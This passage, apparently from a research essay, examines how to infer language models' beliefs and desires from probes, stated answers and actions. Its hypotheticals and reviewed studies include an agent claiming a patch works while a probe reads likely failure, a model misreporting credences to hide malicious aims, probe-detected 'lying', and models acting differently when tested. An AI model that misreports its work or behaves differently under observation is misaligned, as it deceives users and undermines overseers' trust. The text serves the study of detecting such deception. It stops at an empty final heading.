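The coding agent that switches to running its test suite at a certain point might have a credence of 0.05 in a bug there and value catching one at 20, or have a credence of 0.25 and value catching one at 4. The rationalization principle permits both interpretations, since both give running the suite an expected value of 1, which is just enough to justify running it. Charity may favour one of them. If the agent has read logs showing that one in twenty similar pieces of code had a bug, 0.05 is the reasonable credence, so the agent values catching a bug at 20.

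We inferred the credence from the logs without assuming anything about what the agent wants. Lewis's version of charity therefore allows an interpreter to start with beliefs, although any conclusion about them is provisional. If a value of 20 implied that the agent cared more about a bug in a throwaway script than about deleting the user's files, we would have some reason to revise the credence.

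The principles make little use of the interpreter's knowledge of Karl's brain. They connect his beliefs and desires to each other, to his language, to the evidence of his senses and to his behaviour. None of them picks out one kind of brain state as a belief, so evidence from a probe gets no special weight on this view, although Lewis's interpreter is free to use it.

### Dennett on patterns in behaviour

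Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the approach of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. Wilder summarises the resulting theory of belief in an essay on the psychology of language models. On this theory, an entity has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a fairly rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes, information and abilities. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define interpretivism similarly in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025).

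One worry is that this makes beliefs a useful fiction. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in some data is real if we could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 decisions about whether to run its tests. Listing them takes 1,000 bits, one for each decision. If a short description of the agent's beliefs and desires correctly predicts all but ten, we need only that description and about 78 bits to list the exceptions, and this saving doesn't depend on who interprets the agent.

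Another interpretation might be just as short and get a different ten decisions wrong. Dennett accepted that there might then be no further fact about which interpretation was correct. The two might attribute different desires to the model, and on his view there might be no fact about which of those desires it has.

According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), a good interpretation makes accurate predictions, makes them in a wide range of circumstances, and makes them easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground does badly on the second criterion, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall. Explaining someone's coffee purchase by their desire for coffee does well on it, because we can also predict that they won't want more after several cups.

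Language models do fairly well by this standard. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask about Lu, it may reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, we could explain the reply from the model's weights and training text, but it is much easier to predict if we suppose the model believes what we told it. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretivists could therefore reasonably credit models with beliefs and desires, even though models sometimes contradict themselves. They don't expect better knowledge of a model's internals to change this, just as better neuroscience would not show that people have no beliefs.

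David Chalmers offers a way to use this approach without settling what belief is. He says a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* applies these terms to the systems we chat with and leaves open whether those systems have real beliefs. The holism objection still applies, because Chalmers defines quasi-beliefs by interpretation. A probe reading could be evidence that a model has a quasi-belief, but it could not by itself give the model one.

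### Differently grown bushes and a lookup table

Two imaginary cases show why interpretivism is attractive and why it is hard to accept. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), compared people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into the shape of identical elephants, with twigs and branches arranged differently inside each one. If two people say and do the same things in every situation, it seems wrong to deny that they share a belief just because their brains store it differently.

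We can build two language models like this. Suppose the later layers of a model compute the log-odds of answering "safe" as w · h, where h is an activation and w is a list of weights. We make a second model by applying the same rotation R to every activation and to the weights that read it. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change the result of multiplying them in this way, so:

(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

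The second model gives the same answers as the first to every question, but a probe for one would fail on the other. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers and the second model's are rotated by a quarter-turn. Then (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), and a probe that reads only the first number would read 0 instead of 3.

This is a good argument against identifying a belief with a particular pattern of numbers, but not against probing, because we could train a new probe for the second model. A harder case for probing would be a model that behaved like the first but represented truth separately for every subject, with no general truth direction. Uniformity is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, so by their standard this model's representations would be less belief-like, while an interpretivist would say it had exactly the same beliefs as the first model.

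Ned Block's example, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), supports the opposite conclusion. Programmers have written down a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. A machine looks up the conversation so far in this table and prints the reply. The machine could discuss umbrellas as well as Ben can, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own.

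Lederman and Mahowald discuss a much simpler program, the early chatbot ELIZA, which they treat as a lookup table. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, they say, its being a lookup table would explain its behaviour better than beliefs would, because we could use that explanation to predict its mistakes. That reply doesn't extend to Block's machine, which makes no such mistakes and whose responses no one could predict by searching the table. By their three standards, the best explanation of the machine's behaviour seems to be that it has beliefs.

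An interpretivist could accept this result, or could require beliefs to arise from the right sort of internal process. They could also fairly answer that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every 20-token prompt would need about 10⁹⁴ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about storing all of GPT-3's outputs. But a machine that could not exist can still be a counterexample to a theory of what belief is. It also shows a limit of probing. Smith and colleagues note that the internal workings of such a table would presumably contain no pattern that a classifier could use to detect a new lie.

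### The representationalist reply

Representationalists think having a belief involves an internal state that represents something. Goldstein and Levinstein take this approach when they ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Representationalists can explain what is wrong with Block's machine, because nothing in the table represents umbrellas in a form the machine could use to work out a new answer. They can also say that Ben's belief about the rain causes him to pick up his umbrella. It is harder to see how a pattern in Ben's behaviour could be the cause, because picking up the umbrella is part of the pattern.

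They can also deny that a belief's dependence on desire prevents us from identifying the belief first. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis decided that his original statement of the problem was too individualistic because it considered Karl apart from others of his kind. If a brain state plays the role of a particular belief in people generally, Karl may have that belief when he is in that state, even if it does not play its usual role in him.

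This gives an interpretivist a reason to care about internal states. Suppose a direction in a model's activations behaves like a belief about drug safety in thousands of ordinary sessions. In another session, the direction indicates "unsafe", but the model outputs that the drug is safe. We could attribute the belief that the drug is unsafe because of the state's usual role, without first interpreting that session. We would still need to have interpreted the ordinary sessions and to decide whether the relevant kind is this model or language models in general.

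Some true descriptions of what a system thinks or wants may not correspond to any one internal state, which is a problem for representationalists. Dennett's example was a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the program represented this aim, which emerged from the way it chose its moves. Smith and colleagues imagine a program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could exploit that tendency, but the program might find each attack by searching possible moves afresh, with no representation of discovered attacks for a probe to detect.

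In Dennett's example, the attitude that has no representation of its own is closer to a desire than to a belief. It would suit the belief-relative account if models represented beliefs explicitly but not desires, because the account needs an independent source of beliefs but allows desires to be patterns in what an agent is disposed to do. A model might explicitly represent whether code has a bug without representing how much bugs matter to it.

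### Desire, belief and action as a triad

Smith and colleagues present the interpreter's problem as a triad of desires, beliefs and actions. If we know two of these, we can often predict or infer the third. They take a pragmatic view, based on Dennett's, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it does. They think an explicit representation might be enough for belief but is not necessary.

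We know that most animals want to eat, escape danger, fight rivals and mate, so we can watch what a dog does around unattended food and infer what it thinks about the food. Smith and colleagues argue that we are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of language models, so we can't use one to infer the other from behaviour. Knowing that developers trained a model to reduce its prediction error does not help much, because the model may not have that goal. Similarly, natural selection favours animals that pass on their genes, but animals don't generally think about doing so.

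A language model's actions can also be hard to identify. In a conversation, a model has no clear way to act except by saying something. If it contradicts itself, we may not know which statement to treat as an assertion and which as an action that reveals what it really thinks. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying agents that can change files or run programs, because their actions can differ more clearly from their statements.

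Researchers use probes to try to read a model's beliefs directly. They can instead try to set its desires, by telling it what to value, and then infer its beliefs from its choices. Smolin and Wilder used this approach to produce the most developed behavioural alternative to probing.

### Inferring a credence from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used two kinds of case besides the patients with possible kidney disease. In one, a model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the other, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. The researchers tested nine models.

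The 16 outputs for each case were a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision, such as whether to recommend screening a patient, came without payoffs. The other 12 were four choices, each presented in three forms. In one form, the prompt set a threshold, such as screening any patient with at least a 5% chance of disease. In another, missing a real case counted as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model could take a bet that would gain 19 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point if not. Someone who wanted as many points as possible would take the bet at any credence of at least 5%, so all three forms should lead to the same decision. The other three choices used thresholds of 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

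Smolin and Wilder related all 16 outputs to a single hidden number for each case, z, which stands for the model's credence:

log-odds of saying yes to question j = aⱼ + bⱼ × log-odds of z, with bⱼ > 0

average stated probability = z

The constants aⱼ and bⱼ are the same for every case of a given kind. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z equal −aⱼ/bⱼ, and bⱼ determines how sharply its choices change around that point. If that point corresponds to a credence of 0.05, a model whose credence is 0.1 would say yes about 68% of the time if bⱼ were 1 and about 82% if it were 2.

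The equations also include the assumption that, once we know z, one answer doesn't further help us predict another, so everything the 16 outputs have in common must come from that one number. This could easily have been false. For example, a model might have had one tendency to give high probabilities and a separate tendency to gamble. But when Smolin and Wilder allowed two hidden numbers, or replaced the straight lines in the equations with more flexible curves, the predictions were no better.

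They estimated the constants from one set of cases and tested the predictions on others. They inferred z from a model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the strongest models, z explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Accuracy generally increased with capability and was much lower for weaker models.

Smolin and Wilder also made predictions about forms of decision and kinds of case that they had not used to fit the equations. For example, they could fit the equations to thresholds and costs in Werewolf and kidney disease, then predict bets about experiments. For the strongest models, these predictions distinguished yes answers from no answers almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. We would expect this if those models had credences that they could apply to unfamiliar choices. It is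 also close to what Evans wanted from a belief, although here the prompts supplied the different projects.

The stated probability alone predicted the models' choices nearly as well as the other outputs combined. In the best models, its margin above chance (a score of 0.5) was over 90% of theirs. For example, if the other outputs together scored 0.90 and the stated probability scored 0.87, the margins would be 0.40 and 0.37, a ratio of about 93%. For questions like these, a probe could add little to our ability to predict such a model's choices. But the prompts gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, and in such situations stated beliefs are least likely to differ from beliefs measured in other ways.

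Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief requires a particular internal state. They think behavioural work complements research on activations because it specifies the behaviour whose internal causes researchers should look for. They also warn that a model might implement something like belief quite differently from a person. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

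### What the equation assumes about preferences

By requiring bⱼ to be positive, Smolin and Wilder assume that a model becomes more likely to act as its credence rises. Whether this is right depends on what the model wants. Let d₁ be how much the model prefers screening a patient to not screening them if the patient has the disease, and d₀ how much it prefers screening if the patient doesn't. The expected advantage of screening is then:

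p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀

This rises with p only if d₁ is greater than d₀. The researchers therefore don't need to know how much the model cares about missed cases, but they do assume that it would rather screen the sick than the healthy.

Suppose a model instead wanted people with kidney disease to go unscreened. The more confident it was that a patient had the disease, the less likely it would be to recommend screening. If it reported its credences honestly, the equations would fit its decisions badly, and we might wrongly conclude that it had no coherent beliefs. If it reported one minus its credence, such as 0.1 when its credence was 0.9, the equations would fit perfectly, and we would mistake a malicious, well-informed model for a well-meaning one with false beliefs.

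An interpreter applying the principle of charity would favour reversing both the beliefs and the preferences, because the interpretation on which the model means well makes it wrong about many patients whose medical histories it has read. Smolin and Wilder could check for this by comparing the inferred credences with records of which patients had the disease, although their equation does not include this check.

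The assumption also applies only to choices between two options with fixed payoffs. A sensible model might ask for a second opinion when its credence was near 0.5 but not when it was near 0 or 1. Its chance of asking would then not keep rising with its credence, even though the model had ordinary beliefs and wanted the patient to get the right treatment.

Wilder's essay gives the general reason for making some assumption of this kind. Strange enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour, as in the example of Ben's umbrella, so an interpreter needs a standard for how beliefs, desires and actions ought to fit together. Predictable behaviour is not enough to show that something has beliefs, since we can also predict many things that have none.

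### Studying behaviour in many contexts

Friedman and Duede also put behaviour first, but they want researchers to observe a much wider range of it. They suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it retains. They argue that we can exclude rival explanations of what we find inside a model only by seeing what it does across these contexts.

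The interpretivist objection draws on an argument that John Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Some fish find objects by producing weak electric fields, and change their signals when another fish's field interferes. Researchers first studied this by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish hunting, they realised that signals covering the whole body came mainly from other fish, while prey produced much more localised ones. They then applied localised signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, we may need to know what a language model normally does before we can recognise what one of its internal states is for.

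Testing a language model in only one context can lead us to attribute a more general belief than it has. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers identified a layer of a model that seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited it so that the model answered "Rome". The model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a change of belief. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower.

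Friedman and Duede think studying behaviour can answer some practical questions without settling what a model believes. They cite Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models about subjects such as banning single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices changed. Someone deploying a model needs to know this, whether or not we say its beliefs changed.

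Friedman and Duede acknowledge that internal methods may produce important results, though they do not expect these methods to contribute the most. Their best point is that an internal finding may need context before we can interpret it. When a Claude model plans a rhyme, a word it considers but does not choose can still influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as evidence against calling the plan an intention, since intending something usually means settling on it. Friedman and Duede reply that people often act in ways that keep a second plan available, so the same internal evidence might fit an intention.

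But even if we observed more choices of the same kind, different combinations of credence and concern about bugs would still explain a coding agent's behaviour equally well. Friedman and Duede also recognise that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers may therefore be unable to arrange the contexts that matter most.

An interpretivist must also decide which behaviour belongs to one agent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The models' decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning. Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, and these results give an interpretivist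 some reason to interpret each thread separately. But a single thread may contain too little behaviour to rule out all but one interpretation, which would make internal evidence more valuable.

### Internal evidence for an interpretation

A middle position is that a probe's reading is evidence for an interpretation but cannot settle it alone. Interpretivists can accept this because the dispositions they care about include what a model would do in untested situations. If a model has reliably avoided a drug when a certain activation was present, finding that activation in a new session is evidence about how the model would behave if asked to plan a patient's evening.

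Suppose we think it equally likely that a model believes a drug is unsafe and that it doesn't, and that a probe reads "unsafe" 90% of the time when a model has this belief and 20% of the time when it doesn't (these numbers are invented). A reading of "unsafe" then raises the odds that the model has the belief to 4.5 to 1. If the model goes on to plan a schedule that keeps the drug away from a dinner with wine, and such a schedule is three times as likely if it has the belief, the odds rise to 13.5 to 1. This calculation treats the reading and the schedule as independent evidence. Estimating the probe's reliability also requires cases in which we already know what the model believes.

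*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about reading beliefs from a model's internals. If several incompatible interpretations satisfy every constraint, there may be no unique list of beliefs and desires for Chalmers's thought logger to record, and the log would depend on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints.

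Some of this indeterminacy is harmless. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at work and says they left their keycard at home. We may be unable to say whether they believe the card is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, but this makes no difference to what we think they want. Indeterminacy between a credence of 0.05 and one of 0.25 is more serious, because we then couldn't say how much a coding agent cares about bugs.

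Internal readings might reduce this indeterminacy if we apply the interpretivist's demand for consistency to them directly. Suppose a probe reads 0.05 for "this code has a bug", and we want to know whether the agent's credence is really 0.05 or whether the probe has stretched a credence of 0.25. We can also probe "at least one of these two pieces of code has a bug", where the pieces are equally doubtful and unrelated. By the laws of probability, the credence in that statement should be:

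1 − (1 − p)²

If p is 0.05, this is about 0.10. If p is 0.25, it is about 0.44, which a probe that stretched all log-odds by the same factor would report as about 0.34. A reading near 0.34 would therefore be evidence for 0.25, without assuming anything about what the agent wants. Smolin and Wilder could test their scale in the same way, by asking for decisions about combinations of events.

This test requires the agent's credences to be fairly coherent, and the probe to treat simple and combined statements alike. Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence in the models they studied, so the test might yield a range of possible scales rather than a single scale. Even a range could rule out some desires that would otherwise fit the agent's choices.

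The weight a probe reading deserves also depends on how much of the model's behavior conflicts with it. If a probe with a good record reads "unsafe" for a drug that the model recommends in one strange conversation, we might trust the probe and look for a motive. But suppose the model also recommends the drug to doctors, builds treatment plans around it and defends it when challenged, and nothing else it does suggests any doubt. We would then have better reason to think the probe was wrong.

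## When probed, stated and enacted beliefs disagree

Suppose a coding agent writes a patch to fix a bug and tells its user that the patch works. When asked, it puts the chance of failure at 2%, but a probe gives its credence that the patch fails as 95%. The agent installs the patch but keeps a backup of the old code, as if the patch might fail. The desire we attribute to the agent depends on whether we use its stated, probed or enacted belief about the patch.

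Suppose the agent believes that the patch works. Its statement would leave the user correctly informed if that belief were true, so the obvious desire to attribute is a desire to inform. The backup is harder to explain. Let keeping a backup have a disutility of 1 unit for the agent, and let L be the value it places on being able to restore the old code if the patch fails. As with the test suite, keeping a backup makes sense only if the agent's credence that the patch fails, multiplied by L, is at least 1. If that credence is 0.02, L must be at least 50, so the agent would have to care a great deal about the old code.

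If the agent believes that the patch fails, its statement would misinform the user. The statement might still win the user's approval, at least until the user runs the code, so a desire for approval is a better explanation. This assumes that the agent expects good news to please the user, which a probe for whether the patch works does not measure. The backup now makes sense if L is only about 1.05.

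We can't infer the enacted belief without assuming something about what the agent wants. Suppose the agent accepts the user's statement that losing the old code would be ten times as bad as making a backup. Keeping the backup then makes sense if the agent's credence that the patch will fail is at least 0.1. If installing the patch makes sense only when it is more likely to work than not, that credence is also at most 0.5. An agent with a credence in this range seems to want to limit the damage from a possible failure, but we assumed much of that desire to get the range.

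| Belief source | Credence that the patch fails | Desire it supports | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.02 | To inform the user | Why the agent keeps a backup it almost certainly won't need |
| Probed | 0.95 | To win approval | Why the agent doesn't write a better patch |
| Enacted | 0.1 to 0.5 | To limit damage | Why the agent tells the user there is almost no risk |

Further observations would help us choose. We could tell the agent that this user gives high ratings for honest reports of failure. An agent that thinks the patch works and wants to inform the user should still say that it works, while one that thinks the patch fails and wants approval should now admit the failure. We could also offer the agent time to write another patch, which should appeal much more to an agent with a credence of 0.95 than to one with a credence of 0.2. To test whether the backup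 reflects any doubt, we could see whether the agent also keeps one before a change that can't break anything, such as correcting a typo in a comment. If it does, it is probably following a routine.

### When a probe and a statement disagree

By 2023, some researchers had concluded from disagreements between probes and answers that language models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probability each model gave to an answer with a linear probe's reading of whether the answer was correct. In one example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives that answer only a 0.1 chance of being correct. The researchers distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

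- **Confabulation:** the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.

They kept the word "deception" from earlier work but did not mean that the models intended to mislead anyone. Even in this weak sense, deception was common in only one of their three datasets, and the probes also made many errors there. Most disagreements were of the other two kinds. On science exam questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5% of the time. If the answers had only left out part of what the probe could detect, combining them with the probe would not have improved its accuracy.

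The probes' main advantage was calibration. Their probabilities stayed close to how often the answers were correct, even when the models were overconfident. This is not very surprising, because the probes, unlike the models, had learned from many labelled examples. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled questions, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three datasets. Similarly, a probe trained on thousands of patches with known outcomes might learn that patches like this one usually fail, even if the agent has never drawn that conclusion.

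More recent work gives stronger evidence that models encode facts they don't state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared how much factual knowledge models held internally with how much they expressed, and found hidden knowledge to varying degrees. In the most extreme case, a model scored perfectly on the internal measure for a question but was very unlikely to produce the answer even once in repeated attempts. It would be a mistake to explain this by a desire to keep the answer secret. If our coding agent almost never said "the patch fails", whatever the user rewarded, its claim that the patch works would be little evidence of what it wants.

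A probe can also detect an error without detecting whether it will affect the final answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave multi-step arithmetic problems to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and put a wrong answer into an earlier step. Probes detected the wrong answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and also worked on kinds of error missing from their training data. But the same probes could not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

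The models' outputs gave no sign of the error. The four models running without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in 258 problems each. When the researchers asked for confidence scores, the answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the models were wrong about equally often at both ends. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the faulty step, the probe detected errors much less often, but the final answers hardly improved. The probe may therefore have detected something that had little to do with why the models got the answers wrong, so its readings may not show that the models knew about the error and kept quiet. Similarly, a reading of "it fails" for our patch could come from an earlier mistake in the session that no longer affects the code.

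*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared probes with larger models' answers about hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's cards in a form of poker. The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different, cruder method of reading the activations. To check that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves, the researchers trained equally simple predictors on the information in the prompt. These predictors came close to the probes only at estimating how often an opponent would choose each move, and were near chance at harder tasks such as identifying the opponent's type.

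So the models had done much of the inference. But Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate information a linear probe can extract, and acknowledge that this may not be a belief in the philosophical sense. By this definition, a model's internal belief can be more accurate than any information that guides its choices.

### When a statement and an action disagree

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, had seven models bet on real events. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence both by asking for it and from the probabilities of its answers. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it for the bet that would maximise a stated utility function. A model that gives an event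 a 60% chance when the market gives it 40% should bet that the event will happen.

The models bet on the side their stated confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they seemed to understand the task. Their bets were also consistent with each other, as they tended to choose the same side under two different utility functions, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90.

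The market's probability complicates this result because it is evidence about the event, and the prompt described the market as fair. A model might sensibly have moved from 60% towards the market's 40%. That would explain a smaller bet, but not a bet against the event, since a model that had moved to 50% should still have bet that the event would happen. A model that had moved all the way to 40% would have had no reason to prefer either side.

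In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A model that wants to be right should give up its least confident answers first. The researchers scored models from 1, if higher confidence always meant sticking to an answer more often, to −1, if it always meant sticking to it less often. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when they measured confidence by how often it repeated an answer, but −0.89 when they used token probabilities. By the first measure, the model seems to defend what it believes, but by the second it seems to give in most readily when it is surest, as if it cared more about agreeing with the user. An observer therefore has to choose among measures of what a model says, as well as between statements and probes.

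Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four medical tasks, including heart disease and fever in children. Their tests required no assumptions about what a model wants. They asked for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other, and let the models decline to diagnose. The diagnosis added information to the stated probability in all 16 combinations of task and model. Using it with the probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama but only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the choices also shifted clearly in one direction as the stated probability rose.

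We could run the same test on our coding agent by collecting many patches that it says have a 2% chance of failure. If the patches it makes a backup for fail more often than the others, its choice of when to make a backup reflects information missing from its statements. We could then repeat the test using patches that all have the same probe reading. If the backups no longer help to predict failure, the probe has captured that missing information. But this test can't show why the information is missing from the statements. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests.

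The gap between statements and actions may come from a lack of reasoning instead of an unusual desire. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgements about whether they need an external tool with whether they call one. On tasks that always required a tool, the version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning judged correctly but acted wrongly 42.58 percentage points more often than the reverse. In the version with reasoning, the difference was only 1.96 points. If we had taken the first model's judgements as its beliefs, we might have concluded that it did not want to finish its tasks. It seems more likely that the model's correct judgement did not affect its choice of action until it could reason. Smolin and Wilder found that the statements and choices of the most capable recent models are fairly coherent, so this problem may be shrinking.

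### When a probe and an action disagree

Few experiments have directly compared probed beliefs with actions, although this comparison matters most for inferring desires from behaviour. The two most relevant are from 2026. In the first, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the payoffs their models would have received if they had chosen the best action given their probed beliefs. These were higher than the models' actual payoffs in about 95% of games.

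One of their prompts gives the following payoffs for a game against an opponent who also chooses A or B:

| Model's action | If the opponent plays A | If the opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

B earns more in that round whatever the opponent does, so no belief about the opponent's next move could make A the better choice for a model that wants points. If we explained a choice of A by the model's beliefs about that move, we would have to conclude that it wanted fewer points. Sobotka and colleagues found that models tend to favour a particular letter, which explains some of the bad choices. Steering the models' activations towards a given belief had only a weak effect on their actions. Stating the belief in the prompt had more influence, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

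Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, went further and inferred the model's preferences as well. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small maze in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to read where the model was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From its moves, they inferred how much it valued reaching each possible state. They then calculated:

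belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the model's move

Both expected values use the probed belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives a 0.8 chance that the model is beside the door and a 0.2 chance that it is one square away. Moving right is worth 3 if the model is beside the door and 1 if it is one square away. Moving up is worth 1 and 2 in those same positions. The expected values are then 2.6 for right and 1.2 for up, so if the model moves up, the gap is 1.4.

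Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes became less accurate after reasoning, identifying the exact square 13.1% of the time instead of 34.8%, so the gap doesn't seem to have shrunk because the model worked out where it was. The gap also shrank by a similar amount among decisions for which all the probes were correct.

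These numbers depend on the inferred preferences, which predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues also inferred the preferences as if the model always knew its true position, and only afterwards combined them with the probed beliefs. A large gap could therefore mean that the model failed to act on its beliefs, or that the researchers had its preferences wrong. They acknowledge that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, presumably not because it wanted to hit the wall.

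### A prompt that changes the belief

A prompt can also change a model's belief, so that the model contradicts an earlier answer without lying. Smith and colleagues think this happened when they told Gemini it was Qwen. They contrast this with prompts from MASK, a test of honesty that casts the model in roles such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach. When they told Gemini after those prompts that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself correctly. The larger models they tested also generally judged most kinds of MASK prompt to be unlikely in real use. A false statement made in such a role is not good evidence of either a changed belief or a wish to deceive.

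The probe may be what changes, too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3, a model from Google. To stop it from merely detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, they included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They then measured, for each question:

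margin = reading for the correct answer − reading for the wrong answer

A positive margin means the probe favours the correct answer. After a conversation in which the model had seemed to claim consciousness, the margin for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences) went from positive to negative, so the probe now favoured the incorrect answers. The same happened with questions about chakras after a conversation about their spiritual power. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to zero, but it still got 95% of general science questions right.

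Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. When the conversation was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. Openly fictional stories changed the readings much less. The replayed conversations changed the readings even when another model had written them.

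This is a problem for anyone using a probe on a long coding session. If the user keeps insisting that the patch is fine, the agent may come to believe it, and a reading from a fresh conversation would be out of date. A reading from the same session might be no better, because the direction could have flipped for that topic. Checking the probe on general facts wouldn't reveal the problem, since those readings hardly changed in the experiments. We would need to check it on closely related claims with known answers, such as whether a test failed when both the user and the agent saw the result.

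### Who holds the belief?

A probe and a statement can disagree without contradiction if they belong to different believers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider several candidates for what has the beliefs associated with a language model. They reject the model in general, partly because it behaves so differently across conversations, and think three others deserve serious attention:

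- The virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- The instance-persona is the part of a conversation in which the model has one persona, a stable character with its own values and traits.
- The model-persona is the set of mechanisms that produce a given persona wherever it appears.

Beckmann and Butlin's case for the virtual instance relies on attention, which lets a model use stored activations from earlier in the conversation. If the software switches to a different model halfway through, the new model has to reprocess the whole text and build its own activations. They conclude that the conversation then has two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers would count one.

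The case for personas comes from experiments in which editing a few directions in a model's activations changes its behaviour across many subjects. Beckmann and Butlin ran one such experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then edited the stored activations from its earlier replies towards those of a helpful assistant, without changing the text, and it called itself a language model every time. They interpret the flips that Lampinen and colleagues found as evidence that a truth direction may track what the current persona takes to be true. But they also cite evidence that a superficial role, such as playing a historical figure, leaves a model's representations of truth largely intact.

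To attribute a desire, we have to combine the beliefs and actions of a single believer. Suppose the software starts a new conversation to write the report to the user, and that conversation contains a summary of the work but not the agent's doubts. If the believer is the virtual instance, one instance kept the backup because it thought the patch might fail, and another sincerely told the user that the patch works. Neither needs to have wanted approval. If the same instance did both in one conversation, its stated and enacted beliefs do conflict, unless its persona changed in between. On the model-persona view, the two conversations might still belong to one believer, whose beliefs vary as much as a forgetful person's.

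### Which belief should we use?

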